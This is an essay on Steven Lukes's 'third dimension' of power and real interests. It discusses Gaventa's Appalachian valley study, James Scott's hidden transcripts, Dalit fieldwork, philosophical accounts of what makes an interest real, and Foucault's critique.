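Clear Fork Valley was an extreme case. A single absentee landlord owned nearly all of it, the mountains isolated it, and the mining companies leased their land from the landlord. Gaventa recognised that hidden forms of power are easiest to detect in closed or colonial societies, and the valley attracted him partly because it resembled one but lay inside an industrial democracy. His study can show that such power is possible under an elected government, but not how common it is in a city like New Haven, where people who dislike one employer or newspaper can try another.

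The valley was less unusual within its own region. In eleven coal counties of eastern Kentucky, 31 people and companies controlled 80 per cent of the coal wealth, and in fourteen counties of West Virginia 25 landowners held nearly half the land. In a study from about the same time as Gaventa's book, scholars, students and residents searched the land records of more than 80 counties in six states and documented how unequal ownership was. This evidence extends Gaventa's account of inequality beyond the valley, but not his account of acceptance, since land records don't show what tenants thought.

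### The valley in 2016

Gaventa returned to the subject in conference remarks, *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited* (2018), and in an article of the same title (2019). He describes the article as an update based on secondary sources, with no new fieldwork.

The poverty rate in the valley's four counties was still between 22 and 38 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent nationally, and almost all the mining jobs had gone. The main change was in voting. In 2016 about 80 per cent of voters there chose Donald Trump. Gaventa remembered the valley as Democratic, but the four counties together had been evenly divided, with Republican presidential candidates taking between 44 and 56 per cent of the vote from 1976 to 2000. Their share rose from 61 per cent in 2004 to 82 per cent in 2020, so Trump sped up a shift that was already under way.

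Many commentators asked why poor people were voting against their own interests, and some blamed their culture. Although Gaventa had earlier applied the third dimension of power to Appalachia, he mostly explains the vote by reasons the voters could have given themselves, not by the powerful having misled them. Roosevelt and Kennedy had won the region by paying attention to it and backing that attention with public programmes. Later Democrats scarcely visited, and Hillary Clinton spoke dismissively of coal's future, while Trump promised to bring the mines back. The promise failed, since there were fewer mining jobs at the end of 2018 than in Barack Obama's last year as president. Gaventa does think that a candidate who merely seems to speak for neglected people can shape their preferences. But people are often wrong about politicians' promises, and few would take that as a sign of domination.

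Gaventa also points out that turnout in the central coalfields was among the lowest in the country, so 80 per cent of the votes represented well under 80 per cent of the people. He suggests that not voting may express distrust of national politics or opposition to it, whereas in 1980 he had interpreted non-participation as a symptom of powerlessness. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the turnout figures do not favour either.

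Besides the vote, Gaventa describes local organising, which he believes is much stronger than when he first arrived. Two groups that began in communities controlled by mining companies, Statewide Organizing for Community eMpowerment in Tennessee and Kentuckians for the Commonwealth, now work across their states. They have fought destructive mining and unequal taxation, an issue hardly anyone dared to raise in 1970. Other groups have set up community land trusts. Outside the valley, teachers in West Virginia won a statewide strike in 2018, in a state where 69 per cent had voted for Trump. After criticism from the political scientist James Scott, Gaventa now accepts that he may have overlooked resistance in his original study because residents hid it from researchers like him.

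Gaventa calls conservative voting and local resistance "two sides of the same coin", and asks why the anger behind the organising never reaches national politics. Answering this requires knowing whether the same people are involved in both. County totals cannot show this, because a few hundred organisers could live among tens of thousands of Trump voters without anyone holding both views. The rise of taxation as a public issue is better evidence for his model. Kentuckians for the Commonwealth grew out of the research into who owned the land, so people there obtained the missing information first and organised afterwards, as the model predicts. However, they may have resented the landlords all along.

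Gaventa and Schwartzman (2026), in *Power and Just Transitions*, follow the valley through coal's decline to the present and find that new forms of power have emerged while old ones remain. For example, in 2019 The Nature Conservancy, a wealthy environmental charity, bought nearly all the valley's forest, partly to earn money from carbon credits. Three years later, a researcher interviewed nearby residents and found that none of them knew about the purchase. They complained instead about the state wildlife agency, which leases the land and makes them buy permits to walk where their families had always hunted and dug ginseng. Several thought that a Chinese or Japanese company owned the forest.

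## Do quiet people accept their condition or only appear to?

In Clear Fork Valley, men who rented their houses from the company would tell a visitor on the porch that it had stolen their fathers' land. The American political scientist James Scott thought most dominated people, like these men, defer to the powerful in public and say something different among themselves. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he argued that they usually see their situation clearly and keep quiet because speaking is dangerous. If he is right, most people who stay quiet do so out of prudence, and the third dimension of power explains little of their silence. Lukes considered this the most plausible rival to his own view, and in 2005 he defended the third dimension mainly against Scott.

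### Public and hidden transcripts

Scott calls the open dealings between the powerful and their subordinates the public transcript. The hidden transcript is what subordinates say and do out of their masters' sight, in taverns, village households, slave quarters or the secret religious meetings of American slaves. His book opens with an Ethiopian proverb that illustrates both: "When the great lord passes, the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." Some of the hidden transcript appears in public in disguise, as a rumour, folktale or joke whose meaning nobody can prove the teller intended. In an essay on everyday resistance, Scott also counts foot-dragging and false compliance as political acts, although people take care that nobody notices them.

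Historians and social scientists mostly have only the public transcript to study. Serfs and slaves flatter their masters in it because flattery benefits them. The masters tend to believe the flattery, and Scott thinks scholars reading the same record often have too.

He aims this argument at theories of false consciousness, the Marxist term for mistaken beliefs or wants that help to keep people in a condition that harms them. In what he calls the thick version, subordinates believe in the values that justify their subordination. A serf, for example, might think his lord deserves his labour. In the thin version, they think only that their condition is natural and inevitable, so the serf may hate working for his lord but cannot imagine an end to it. *Ideology and Self-Emancipation* (Roberts 2024) similarly describes the textbook theory of ideology as the view that ideology makes domination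 seem legitimate, natural, or both.

Scott finds the thick version "generally untenable", above all for slavery, serfdom and untouchability, and he thinks little better of the thin one. Slaves and peasants did imagine a world in which they were free or their masters served them, and they rebelled often, although they almost always lost. If they misjudged their situation, he says, they were too hopeful. This is a good argument against the view that subordinates cannot conceive of another order. It shows less about how many were resigned, because a district with one rising in thirty years was quiet for most of that time, and most people do not join a rising even when it comes.

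Scott allows two exceptions, in what he calls a "paper-thin" theory. People may accept arrangements that keep them low if they expect to rise or escape, or if they have no place at all to talk freely, as in some prisons, psychiatric wards and thought-reform camps. He says neither condition holds in the large systems of domination he studies. But the Indian castes that M. N. Srinivas described could rise within a generation or two, so by Scott's own theory some members of low castes may have accepted the hierarchy.

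The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), calls the book less empirical than Scott's earlier work but no less insightful. The book's examples from many societies are enough to show that hidden dissent is common, but not how many quiet people share it.

### Scott's criticism of Gaventa

Scott thought that by asking why the valley was quiet, Gaventa had probably missed resistance that residents concealed from him. Scott preferred to ask why people with so little power so often act as though they could win. He called the Appalachian study "otherwise perceptive" and said it supported both the thick and the thin theory. Lukes reads this as conceding that shaped consent and hidden dissent can exist together. But the word "otherwise" suggests that Scott was complaining that Gaventa had accepted two theories he should have doubted.

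The stories of stolen land fit Scott's account well, but the union vote does not. The miners who still backed Tony Boyle in 1972 voted by secret ballot, so they had no need to deceive anyone in power, and their votes were probably sincere.

In 2018 Gaventa accepted Scott's criticism and called it one of the most useful the book had received. He added that Scott's question also carries a risk, because a researcher who looks only for defiance may celebrate small local acts without asking whether they add up to any larger change. He wants researchers to ask both questions. His concession was about how much resistance there was, and in the same remarks he restated his claim that power can, in extreme cases, bring people to accept and even defend an unjust order.

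### Lukes's reply

Scott admits that public evidence alone usually cannot show how much deference is prudence and how much is belief, but he advises scholars to interpret compliance as tactical where private evidence is missing. Lukes objects that this assumes the answer to the question. The objection is fair, but it does not affect Scott's case where someone recorded what people said in the slave quarters or the tavern.

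Lukes also questions Scott's choice of cases, most of which involve open coercion. Scott holds that coercion "virtually inoculates" people against believing in what they are forced to do, because a man who obeys to avoid a whipping needs no further reason to obey. Lukes doubts that this is always true. If it is, Scott has studied the cases where shaped beliefs are least likely, and his findings may not carry over to a marriage, or to a town whose main employer never threatens anybody. Scott does cite research on freer societies, including Paul Willis's *Learning to Labour* (1977), which describes the protective cynicism of working-class schoolchildren in England. Lukes accepts this evidence but denies that it rules out widespread shaping of beliefs elsewhere. He is right, but he still needs evidence that such shaping occurs.

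Evidence that a person secretly dissents on some things does not show what else they believe. Lukes says it is simplistic to treat willing and unwilling compliance as mutually exclusive, because people can consent to power and resent how its holders use it. A peasant might mock the lord's steward every night and still believe that God meant there to be lords. Scott considered and rejected the idea that people who pretend for long enough come to believe what they pretend. Lukes sees no need to choose between pretence and sincerity, since one person can pretend about some things and be sincere about others.

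People may also respond to weakness in ways that neither "consent" nor "resignation" describes. Lukes recalls Friedrich Nietzsche's account of how slaves in the Roman Empire created a new morality that recast their lowliness as humility and their wish for revenge as a wish for justice. Lukes grants that this account is polemic, not ethnography. But religious teaching has given many people positive reasons to submit, and a peasant who thinks his submission makes him a better man than his lord is not pretending to accept his condition.

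### Caste and daily sanctions

The earlier discussion of caste treated low castes' readiness to leave their position as evidence against the idea that they had internalised it. Rafanell and Gorringe (2010) draw that conclusion outright in *Consenting to Domination*, arguing that untouchables know they are dominated and conform because other people watch them and punish lapses with ridicule, shame, lost work or violence. Conforming may become routine, as when someone takes off his shoes without thinking as he passes a temple, but he can still question the custom. On their view, the system depends on the "unwilling, but knowing, collusion" of the people at the bottom, and would change if enough of them together stopped colluding.

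The evidence comes from fieldwork in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 1998 and 1999 among Dalits, as many people whom others class as untouchable call themselves. It included 30 group discussions and 62 formal and informal interviews. In one discussion an elderly woman, called Athai in the paper, made the others laugh by acting out how a Dalit woman begs for food, stooping and scratching her head. She then described keeping her sandals on at a market where Dalits were not supposed to wear them. When the shopkeeper asked what she was, she asked whether that affected the colour of her money, and then claimed to belong to a low but touchable caste. Her friends pointed out that she had had to lie, and that she could do so because nobody there knew her and she would be gone in ten minutes.

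Rafanell and Gorringe argue that if Dalits accepted their place, nobody would need sanctions to keep them in it. In one village, the higher-caste shopkeeper near the bus stop poured sweets into Dalit children's hands from a distance, so that half fell on the ground. A labourer called Anandraj then opened a shop in the village, which was his own and where everyone knew him. The shop made no profit, and his employers came under pressure to sack him for having two jobs. Elsewhere in the state, Dalits have been killed for walking down a high-caste street in western clothes.

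This is good evidence that some Dalits do not accept their condition, and that the others know how defiance is punished. It cannot show how many would defy the rules if they could, because a community may punish rebels as harshly when they are one in ten as when they are nine in ten. The fieldwork was also part of research on Dalit movements, so many of the interviewees were activists or leaders, who are the least likely to be quietly content. In a 1979 study of an untouchable community in South India, the anthropologist Michael Moffatt had concluded that its members accepted the cultural basis of the caste order.

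Rafanell and Gorringe think that Lukes contradicts himself by combining consent with resentment, because both belong to people who are aware of being dominated. But people can be only partly aware of it. A man can know exactly how a shopkeeper insults him and still think it proper for his own caste to look down on another. Their complaint still has some force, because if the third dimension is compatible with acceptance, resentment and any mixture of the two, Lukes needs to say what evidence would count against it.

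One such finding would be that people had held egalitarian views all along and were only waiting to act on them. Indrajit Roy reports something close to this in *Equality against hierarchy*. Between 2009 and 2013 he spent time in the northern state of Bihar with the Musahars, a community of mostly landless labourers. When he asked one of them about the "upper castes", the man looked puzzled and asked why he was talking of high and low. Every year the Musahars commemorate Dina and Bhadri, two landless brothers who, according to legend, died fighting oppressive landlords. For a long time they did this quietly within their own hamlets. In the 1980s they began to use loudspeakers, and the privileged castes got the police to enforce a ban. Politicians from the Janata Dal, which won power in the state in 1990, later reined in the police, and nobody has challenged the loudspeakers since.

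The same change of government made people bolder about occupying landlords' estates. Domi Rishi, a communist activist, recalled that the new chief minister "did nothing to help, but he did nothing to hinder us either". He had wanted the land before 1990, so his grievance did not come from the government's tolerance. Its source is less clear. He told Roy that the god Brahma had made everyone equal, which he is unlikely to have learned from his party, but he had also joined a discussion group run by a politically active physician. He was also recalling events from twenty years earlier, and as an activist he had reason to remember that he had always seen through the landlords.

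### Testing the miner's contentment

The miner who told a researcher he had no complaint may have been pretending, resigned, or sincere. We would expect different things of him in each case.

| If the miner is... | With people he trusts | Once the company cannot punish him | Some years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretending to be content | he complains | he speaks up almost at once | he says he always thought so |
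| resigned | he grumbles, but sees no point in doing more | he waits until somebody else succeeds | he asks for more as others win more |
| sincerely content | he says what he told the researcher | he goes on defending the company | he may still defend it, unless he learns something new |

What the miner told the researcher is poor evidence by itself, since she was a stranger in a valley with one landlord. Scott ranked the audiences for a slave's speech from a harsh master to an indulgent one, then whites with no direct authority, and only then free black people and other slaves. DRMacIver (2020) reproduces the list in an online notebook. The researcher would want to hear him talk with a similar range of people, from the foreman and the preacher to his workmates and his wife.

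She should not assume that the most private version is the true one. According to DRMacIver, Scott warned that the hidden transcript belongs to another social order with its own obstacles to honesty. In The Conversation's interview *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, he said that every layer of a group has hidden transcripts. If the men at the bar despise anyone who speaks well of the company, the miner may curse it there to please his friends. A view he expresses to everyone, including people who will think less of him for it, is more likely to be his own.

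Suppose the company then sells the miner his house and leaves the valley. If he denounces the company the same week, he already had the grievance. If he says nothing for a year and then joins a campaign, he may have been resigned, or the campaigners may have persuaded him. All evidence from abnormal times has this difficulty. Continued silence is also ambiguous, because he may be just as afraid of the mine's new owner.

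If a miner still praises the company ten years after it has gone, fear and flattery no longer explain his praise, because the company can neither hurt him nor do him favours. This rules out Scott's explanation in his case but does not establish Lukes's. The company may have taught him to admire it, or he may admire it because it kept the mine open when others closed. The third dimension also does not require the belief to last. If he turns against the company when a doctor tells him about the dust, his earlier contentment depended on not knowing about it, and the company may have kept him from finding out.

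She would also do better to ask him about one thing at a time. He might laugh at the foreman behind his back, keep quiet about the rent because he fears eviction, and honestly believe that the dust is harmless. The hidden transcript would reveal the first two attitudes, but he would tell his wife the same thing about the dust that he told the researcher.

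## What could make an interest "real"?

The miner who tells his wife that the dust is harmless has no hidden grievance, so the researcher needs another reason to say that the company has damaged his interests. She could say that he would want clean air if he knew more, that clean air is good for him whether he wants it or not, or that it would help him get something he already wants, such as a long life. Philosophers have turned each of these answers into an account of what makes an interest real. All three accounts imply that the miner has a real interest in clean air, but they lead to different conclusions about whether he has a real interest in a union, a say in running the mine, or a life somewhere else.

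The choice between definitions of interests has political consequences. Connolly argued in *On 'Interests' in Politics* (1972) that each definition draws our attention to some of people's actual or possible wants and can blind us to the rest. Lukes called his predecessors' definitions liberal and reformist. He called his own radical; it counts what people would want if they were able to choose.

### What he would choose if he knew

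Lukes had to explain what being "able to choose" involves. According to Geoff Smith's article *Must Radicals be Marxists?* (1981), Lukes endorsed a definition by the American political theorist William Connolly. One policy is more in a person's interests than another if, after experiencing the results of both, he would choose it as "the result he would rather have for himself".

By Connolly's test, good ventilation is in the miner's real interest if he would choose it for himself after working twenty years with it and twenty without it. Connolly sensibly requires experience and not just information, because a man who has read that dust scars the lungs may still not know what it is like to be unable to climb his own stairs at fifty. The words "for himself" matter because the miner might put up with the dust so that his sons could have jobs, which would not show that the dust was in his own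 interest.

Nobody can live both lives, so a researcher needs a substitute for comparing them directly. Smith mentions John Stuart Mill's method of ranking pleasures by asking competent people who had experienced both kinds. She could likewise ask men who had moved from a dusty pit to a ventilated one, though how much she learned about the miner would depend on how closely they resembled him.

The philosopher Raymond Geuss examined a similar idea in the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who wanted their theory to free people as well as inform them. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes his summary that such theories make people aware of "hidden coercion" and so enable them to determine their true interests. Pablo Gilabert's *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique* sets out the two tests that Geuss discusses. On the "perfect knowledge" test,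 a person's real interests are those he would form if he knew all the facts about his situation and about what would satisfy him. On the "optimal conditions" test, they are those he would form if he were free, meaning not deprived or coerced and in possession of correct information.

The two tests can give different answers. Suppose the miner learns everything about the dust and about himself, but the company remains his employer and landlord. He would like ventilation, but he might still choose to live with the dust rather than risk losing his house. If he also had enough to live on and nobody to fear, he might not go down a mine at all. A researcher who does not say which conditions she has in mind can therefore reach either conclusion. Ted Benton, an early critic whom Lukes quotes at length, complained that the observer decides which of countless imaginary conditions count.

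Requiring both perfect knowledge and optimal conditions is circular, because poor and frightened people cannot gain full knowledge, and people without full knowledge are not fully free. *A Theory of True Interests in the Work of Amartya Sen* (1999) explains that nobody could therefore ever be in a position to know his true interests. The article suggests dropping this ideal and working out the counterfactual with the person concerned, using what he and the investigator already know. A fasting man and a starving man both go without food, but we can tell them apart by asking what each would do if he had a meal. The miner can hardly imagine perfect freedom, but the researcher could ask him about alternatives he can imagine, such as whether he would want ventilation if it cost him a dollar a week, or if the company could not evict him.

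The alternatives should also stay close to his actual life because the more the researcher corrects, the less the imagined man resembles the miner. If she tells him one fact about dust, his faith, loyalties and pride in his work stay as they were. If she imagines him with a different school, newspaper, church and employer, it is hard to see, as Benton objected, why the resulting preferences should be *his*.

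*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a philosopher who must choose between a teaching post at Oxford and life in Sweden as a professional folk fiddler, and who would come to prefer whichever life he led. Connolly's imaginary chooser, who has experienced both, would have to judge them by tastes he acquired in one of them or by tastes that belong to neither. The paper concludes that a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while leading it. If so, the miner's contentment counts in favour of his life in the valley, and the horror that a better-travelled version of him might feel does not count against it. Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, goes further and argues that someone facing a big decision of this kind may have no reason to choose one option over the other.

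Corrected preferences settle what a person's real interests are only when the different corrected versions of that person would agree. All versions of the miner would want healthy lungs, because a breathless man wants to breathe whatever else he has come to care about. Corrected preferences may not settle whether he has a real interest in leaving the valley, because those versions could disagree about it.

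### What is good for him, wanted or not

Gilabert objects that even a successful test of this sort would not explain what makes an interest real. If a free and well-informed person would choose something, that is evidence that it benefits them, much as agreement among good doctors is evidence that a drug works but does not make it work. On Gilabert's objectivist view, a person has an interest in something if and only if it contributes to their well-being, and some things do so whether or not the person wants them.

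He argues that we want friendship because it is good, and that our wanting it does not make it good. He also points out that people who change their minds about how to live often say that their new aim was better even before they wanted it. This is a strong argument against the view that people's actual desires determine their interests. It is weaker against Connolly, who could say that clean air was always in the miner's interest because he would have chosen it after experiencing both. Leiter (2024), in *How Are Ideologies False?*, confirms that accounts based on idealised desires allow that people can be mistaken about their interests.

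Objectivists still have to say which things are good. Gilabert describes the philosopher Brad Hooker's method of comparing two lives that differ only in the amount of one possible good. Imagine two miners with the same pay, health and good spirits, one of whom knows who owns the mine and has a vote on how it is run. If that miner's life is better for him, and nothing else explains why, then knowledge and self-determination are probably parts of well-being. Gilabert's own list of workers' interests includes both, along with subsistence, personal development, mutually supportive cooperation, concern for others and a positive sense of oneself.

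By this list, the company partly serves the miner's interest in subsistence. It thwarts his interest in knowledge by hiding what the dust does, and his interest in self-determination by making the decisions that govern his working life without him. His interest in self-determination would remain unserved even if the dust were harmless and he were fully informed and did not mind being left out of those decisions. A researcher who relied on corrected preferences would have to accept his indifference.

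Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities is the best-known list of this kind. Capabilities are things people should be able to do or be, such as living in good health, forming their own plan of life, and having some control over their political and material surroundings. Lukes cites her judgement that the seclusion of women in northern India is "incompatible with fully human functioning". She does not treat such a woman's approval of her own modesty as decisive when the woman has no schooling or property rights and would probably be beaten for looking for a job. But a capability is an opportunity that people may decline, so Nussbaum could say that the miner has an interest in being able to speak up at work and still leave him to decide whether to do so.

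Reasonable people disagree about such lists, and Leiter notes that people who defend them typically appeal to intuition or to what they take to be self-evident. Lukes raises the case of fundamentalist Christians who refuse life-saving treatment because they think it violates God's will and would damn them. They have an interest in staying alive and another in living by what they value most, and it is not obvious which is real. Similarly, the miner may be a deacon who regards obedience as a duty and self-determination as pride.

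Gilabert would settle such disagreements through reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and with the findings of social science, and revise whichever is least defensible until they all fit together. He grants that ideology may have produced some of their starting judgements, so he wants people of different classes and backgrounds to take part, and he treats the reflective assent of everyone affected as the final test of whether a view is justified. This is a sensible method, but it may not settle the disagreement, since the deacon may not change his mind. It also brings back the idealised chooser, because people could hardly reach such agreement in the conditions they live in now. Gilabert would answer that their agreement only helps to show which goods belong on the list and does not make them good, but a researcher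 in the valley would still have much the same practical work to do.

A more familiar worry is that anybody who claims to know the miner's good better than he does will feel entitled to run his life. *A Theory of True Interests in the Work of Amartya Sen* cites the Soviet system, which first determined people's needs and then directed production to meet them. Its critics called it a "dictatorship over needs". Gilabert replies that a claim about someone's good can be true without giving anybody the right to impose it. People have a moral right to set the terms on which they live, they often know best what benefits them, and taking part in decisions about one's life is itself one of the goods on the list. Critics should therefore offer their conclusions to the miner as hypotheses for him to discuss. Societies should give people real options for better work without forcing anyone to take them.

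This shows that an objectivist need not be a paternalist, but an objectivist with a different list of goods still could be. A mine inspector who ranked health far above self-determination could agree with Gilabert that some things are good for people regardless of their wants, and then force the miner out of the pit for his own good. The importance Gilabert personally gives to self-determination restrains him from doing the same. In 1974 Lukes was attracted to a stricter rule, that control a person resists can never be in his real interests because he always has a real interest in autonomy. He settled instead for the view that power over someone in his real interests may exist for a short time, but ends once he recognises those interests.

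### Wrong about the means

The miner may be right about what he wants but mistaken about how to get it. Leiter, who tries to reconstruct Karl Marx's idea of ideology, distinguishes intrinsic interests, which are ends in themselves or essential to survival, from extrinsic interests, which are the means of achieving them. He argues that Marx mostly accused people of being wrong about their extrinsic interests.

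The peasants and urban workers who did the fighting in the French Revolution knew that they were badly off under the monarchy. In Marx's view, their mistake was to expect that the personal freedoms and property rights the middle class wanted would emancipate them too, when these made little difference to people without money or education. The economist Thomas Malthus told the poor that relief would only increase the population until its benefits disappeared. He tried to persuade them that their misery was necessary, without denying that they were miserable.

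Suppose the miner wants to live to see his grandchildren grow up, and thinks he can do so while breathing the dust. If the dust is going to kill him at fifty-five, he is wrong, and his silence is helping to defeat his own goal. Because the goal is the miner's own, the researcher does not have to say what he ought to want or guess what a freer man would want in his place. The only remaining question is about cause and effect, which a doctor can answer with X-rays and a record of the ages at which miners died. The miner can accept the answer without giving up anything he values.

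She does not even need to know his ends precisely. *Interests in Political Theory* (1983) quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry's preliminary definition, that a policy is in someone's interests if it "increases his opportunities to get what he wants". Healthy lungs help a man to hunt, work or sing in church, so ventilation is in the miner's interest on almost any guess about what he wants, unless he has to give up something he wants more to get it.

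Errors about means also account for much of what Lukes described. People who put up with their position because they think nothing can change it may be wrong about the facts. The residents Gaventa studied had an end but lacked a means to it, because they did not know who owned their land.

But questions of cause and effect can be much harder than the one about dust. If the miner opposes a union because he thinks the owners would close the pit, he may be right, and the experience of other valleys may not settle it. It is harder still to say whether private property and free markets serve workers in the long run. Leiter points out that Marx thought capitalism was the most effective way to build up productive power, but believed in the middle of the nineteenth century that it had almost finished doing so. Marx was wrong about this, and a mill worker in 1850 who expected the machines to keep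 improving for a long time would have been right. Still, these are disagreements about evidence, which is why errors about means are easier to establish than errors about ends.

This account also takes the person's ends for granted. Leiter concedes that a mistake about how to reach a goal hardly matters if the goal is not worth reaching. If the company has taught the miner to want the manager's good opinion above everything else, then keeping quiet is a good way to get it, and he has made no mistake about means. Marx therefore also needed a claim about ends. He thought that human beings need creative work that goes beyond survival. Leiter finds this claim attractive but does not try to defend it, though he thinks it plausible that people worn down by a lifetime of wage labour might not realise they have this need. A researcher cannot find the deepest kind of influence Lukes had in mind, in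 which power determines what people care about most, by looking for errors about means.

### What an investigator would have to find out

The researcher has three ways to defend the claim that the miner has a real interest in ventilation, and each requires different evidence.

| Account | What she must find out | What would count against her |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected preference: he would choose it if he knew the facts and were free | what he, or miners like him, choose once they have experienced both or have learned the facts and have nothing to fear | they know the facts, fear nobody, and still prefer the mine as it was |
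| Objective good: health is good for him whether he wants it or not | whether the dust harms him, and whether health belongs among the things that are good for people | the dust is harmless, or a better argument shows that health is not good for him in itself |
| Mistaken means: it would help him get what he already wants | what he wants, and whether ventilation would bring him more of it | ventilation makes no difference, or costs him something that he wants more |

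Lukes's view that evidence can support or refute claims about real interests holds best for claims about means. A trial could also refute a claim about corrected preferences, but only if the researcher says beforehand how much knowledge and freedom would be enough. Otherwise, whenever the miner's answer contradicts her claim, she can say he is still too ignorant or too frightened to judge.

On an objectivist view, what miners want does not decide what is good for them, so no survey of miners could refute the claim that self-determination is good for them. Only the factual part of the claim, such as whether the company really denies them a say, can be tested empirically. This is not a fault in itself, since nobody needs an experiment to show that pain is bad. But it means that Lukes must defend a real interest in equality, understood this way, by moral argument and not as an empirical hypothesis.

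By 2005 Lukes had stopped looking for a single answer. He wrote that what counts as a real interest depends on what the investigator is trying to explain and on her methods, which she must justify. Someone who offers a materialist explanation of why workers compromise with their employers will mean material interests, while someone who follows Nussbaum will mean central capabilities. This is reasonable, since people have interests of several kinds, but it lets an investigator change her claim when she can't support it. If she cannot show that the miner would choose a union, she can say that it would be good for him anyway, and if nobody accepts that, she can say that it would raise his wages. She should therefore decide which of these she is claiming before she looks for evidence.

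## Can an outsider know what other people's real interests are?

Suppose the researcher claims that the miner would want ventilation if he knew about the dust and had nothing to fear from the company. Several of Lukes's critics think she could never be in a position to say so. Some doubt that any evidence could bear on the claim. Others doubt that there is any version of the miner free of influence for the claim to describe. Another objection is that she has no right to speak for him, even if her evidence is excellent.

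### When everybody agrees

To tell whether power produced a belief, a researcher has to compare people under that power with people outside it, or at least find a dissenter. If everyone in a community holds the belief, she can do neither. A consensus that people reached freely would then look the same as a manufactured one, so she has no grounds for saying which it is.

Bachrach and Baratz conceded that an observer cannot tell whether power produced an apparent consensus, and presumed that such a consensus was genuine. Lukes remarks that they seem unsure whether power cannot be at work there or whether nobody could find out if it was. The argument supports only the second claim, which gives no more reason to presume that the consensus is genuine than to presume that it is not.

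Polsby went further, arguing that if an analyst may assign real interests to a class, she can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with her, and nothing they do will count against her theory. Her statements would then be "metaphysical rather than empirical". The German sociologist Theodor Geiger had made the same complaint about Marx in 1949, writing that when someone attributes interests to workers regardless of their wishes, "religious mania alone speaks here". Polsby's objection holds against a researcher who accepts no answer but her own. But he would treat agreement between classes as a harmony of interests, and no amount of agreement could refute that assumption either.

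The best reply is that consensus is hardly ever complete. Lukes holds that outside fiction the third dimension of power is never more than partly effective, and he quotes Spinoza's remark that rulers have always found that "individuals were full of their own ideas". The researcher could compare the majority with a few dissenters, newcomers or people who have moved away. This defeats the general argument, which assumes universal agreement, but it helps her less in a particular valley because dissenters are seldom typical. The one miner who complains about the dust may have worked in a cleaner pit or quarrelled with the foreman. His complaint shows that a miner can object to the dust, but not that the others would if the company left them alone.

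Even a good comparison doesn't settle Wolfinger's question of whether power is at work or the researcher's theory of people's interests is wrong. The political scientist R. A. Young made a similar point in 1978. When Lukes treats what people choose under relative autonomy as their real interest, he appears to assume that free people choose what is good for them. *Must Radicals be Marxists?* quotes Young, who found "no compelling reason" to believe this, because it implies that "only power causes men to act against their interests". People drink too much even when no ruling class influences them to, and a miner who owns a mask and knows what the dust does may not wear it because it itches.

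Smith replies in the same article that Lukes doesn't need this assumption. On Smith's reading, free people may well act against their interests, but nobody can have an interest that is unconnected with what they would autonomously prefer. The man with the mask may prefer, when he thinks about it, to be someone who wears it. This reading clears Lukes of the error, but it also means that what the men do after the company leaves is no longer direct evidence of their interests. The researcher would also have to find out which of their choices they stand by.

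### Taking away one power among many

Alan Bradshaw, the book's first published critic, attacked the idea of relative autonomy in 1976. Lukes had accepted that a miner free of the company would still be influenced by his family and church. If the miner's wants do not count when the company has shaped them, it is hard to see why they should count when the church has. But if the researcher strips away one influence after another, she approaches what Bradshaw called "a ridiculously barren, asocial arena", where a person would have no reason to want anything in particular.

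Bradshaw also accused Lukes of "employing a Marxian notion in a very non-Marxist way". A Marxist can infer workers' real interests from their place in the system of production. Lukes will not do that, so he relies on the autonomous chooser to identify them. In his published answer he admitted that his notion was "in a sense Marxist", since it involves real interests, but the autonomous chooser remains just as hard to find.

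Lukes has a better answer, which is that he requires only relative autonomy. To show that the company shaped the miner's view, the researcher can leave the influence of his church, wife and union in place and ask what would change if only the company's influence were removed. Similarly, a doctor can test a drug on patients who are also affected by other things.

If the miner would complain without the company's influence, then the company has kept him from complaining, whatever else has shaped him. But it does not follow that complaining is in his real interest. If the church, rather than the company, had lost its influence over him, he might have wanted something different again, and neither comparison shows which want reflects his real interests. Lukes uses relative autonomy to show both that power made a difference and what the person's interests are, but it can show only the first. To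 identify the miner's interests, the researcher needs a separate reason to think that what he would want without the company is better for him, such as the harm that dust does to lungs.

### The person whom power has made

Foucault's objection goes deeper than Bradshaw's. Bradshaw still accepts that there is a person whose wants the company distorts, but Foucault argues that power forms the person who has the wants. He held that prisons, schools and clinics train people in habits and standards until they apply these to themselves, and that this forms even their ability to judge. He wrote that "there are no spaces of primal liberty" in the network of power. He also held that each society has its own "regime of truth", a set of procedures for deciding what counts as true, so an outsider's opinion of the miner's interests is no more independent of power than the miner's own.

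Lukes answers that Foucault mostly described how institutions were meant to work. Foucault's famous example is the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates would always feel that a guard might be watching. Foucault called it the diagram of a mechanism "reduced to its ideal form", and such a plan is not evidence that prisoners turned out as its designer intended. If power completely formed people, their resistance to it would also be unintelligible, and Foucault would have had no basis for criticising it.

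Foucault retreated from this view late in life, saying that people actively form themselves using patterns they find in their culture. He also distinguished ordinary "games of power" from "states of domination", in which people have extremely little liberty. Lukes finds nothing radical left in this, since sociologists have long known that people learn their roles from the society around them.

Followers of the earlier Foucault have tried to apply his view to evidence. The American political scientist Clarissa Hayward studied two schools in Connecticut. At North End, in a poor and largely black neighbourhood, teachers insisted on obedience, partly because it helped protect children from the dangers of the street. At Fair View, in a rich white suburb, pupils helped to make the rules and argued with their teachers. Hayward denies that the Fair View children were freer, as most people would say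 they were, because norms that nobody there questioned limited them just as firmly. She also reports that the school punished those who broke these norms at least as severely.

Lukes replies that a norm can both constrain and liberate people, and that the norms at Fair View encouraged children to criticise rules and confront authority. He also notes that Hayward describes what people value as "in significant part" the effect of social action, which allows for other causes.

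Lukes successfully rebuts the claim that power forms people entirely, but not the weaker claim that power has helped to form everybody's judgement and that nobody can cleanly separate out its influence. A researcher can say that children at Fair View are better placed to question what they have learned, but not that their conclusions are what they would have thought if nobody had influenced them. This comparison is enough to judge who is more dominated than whom, which is most of what Lukes needs.

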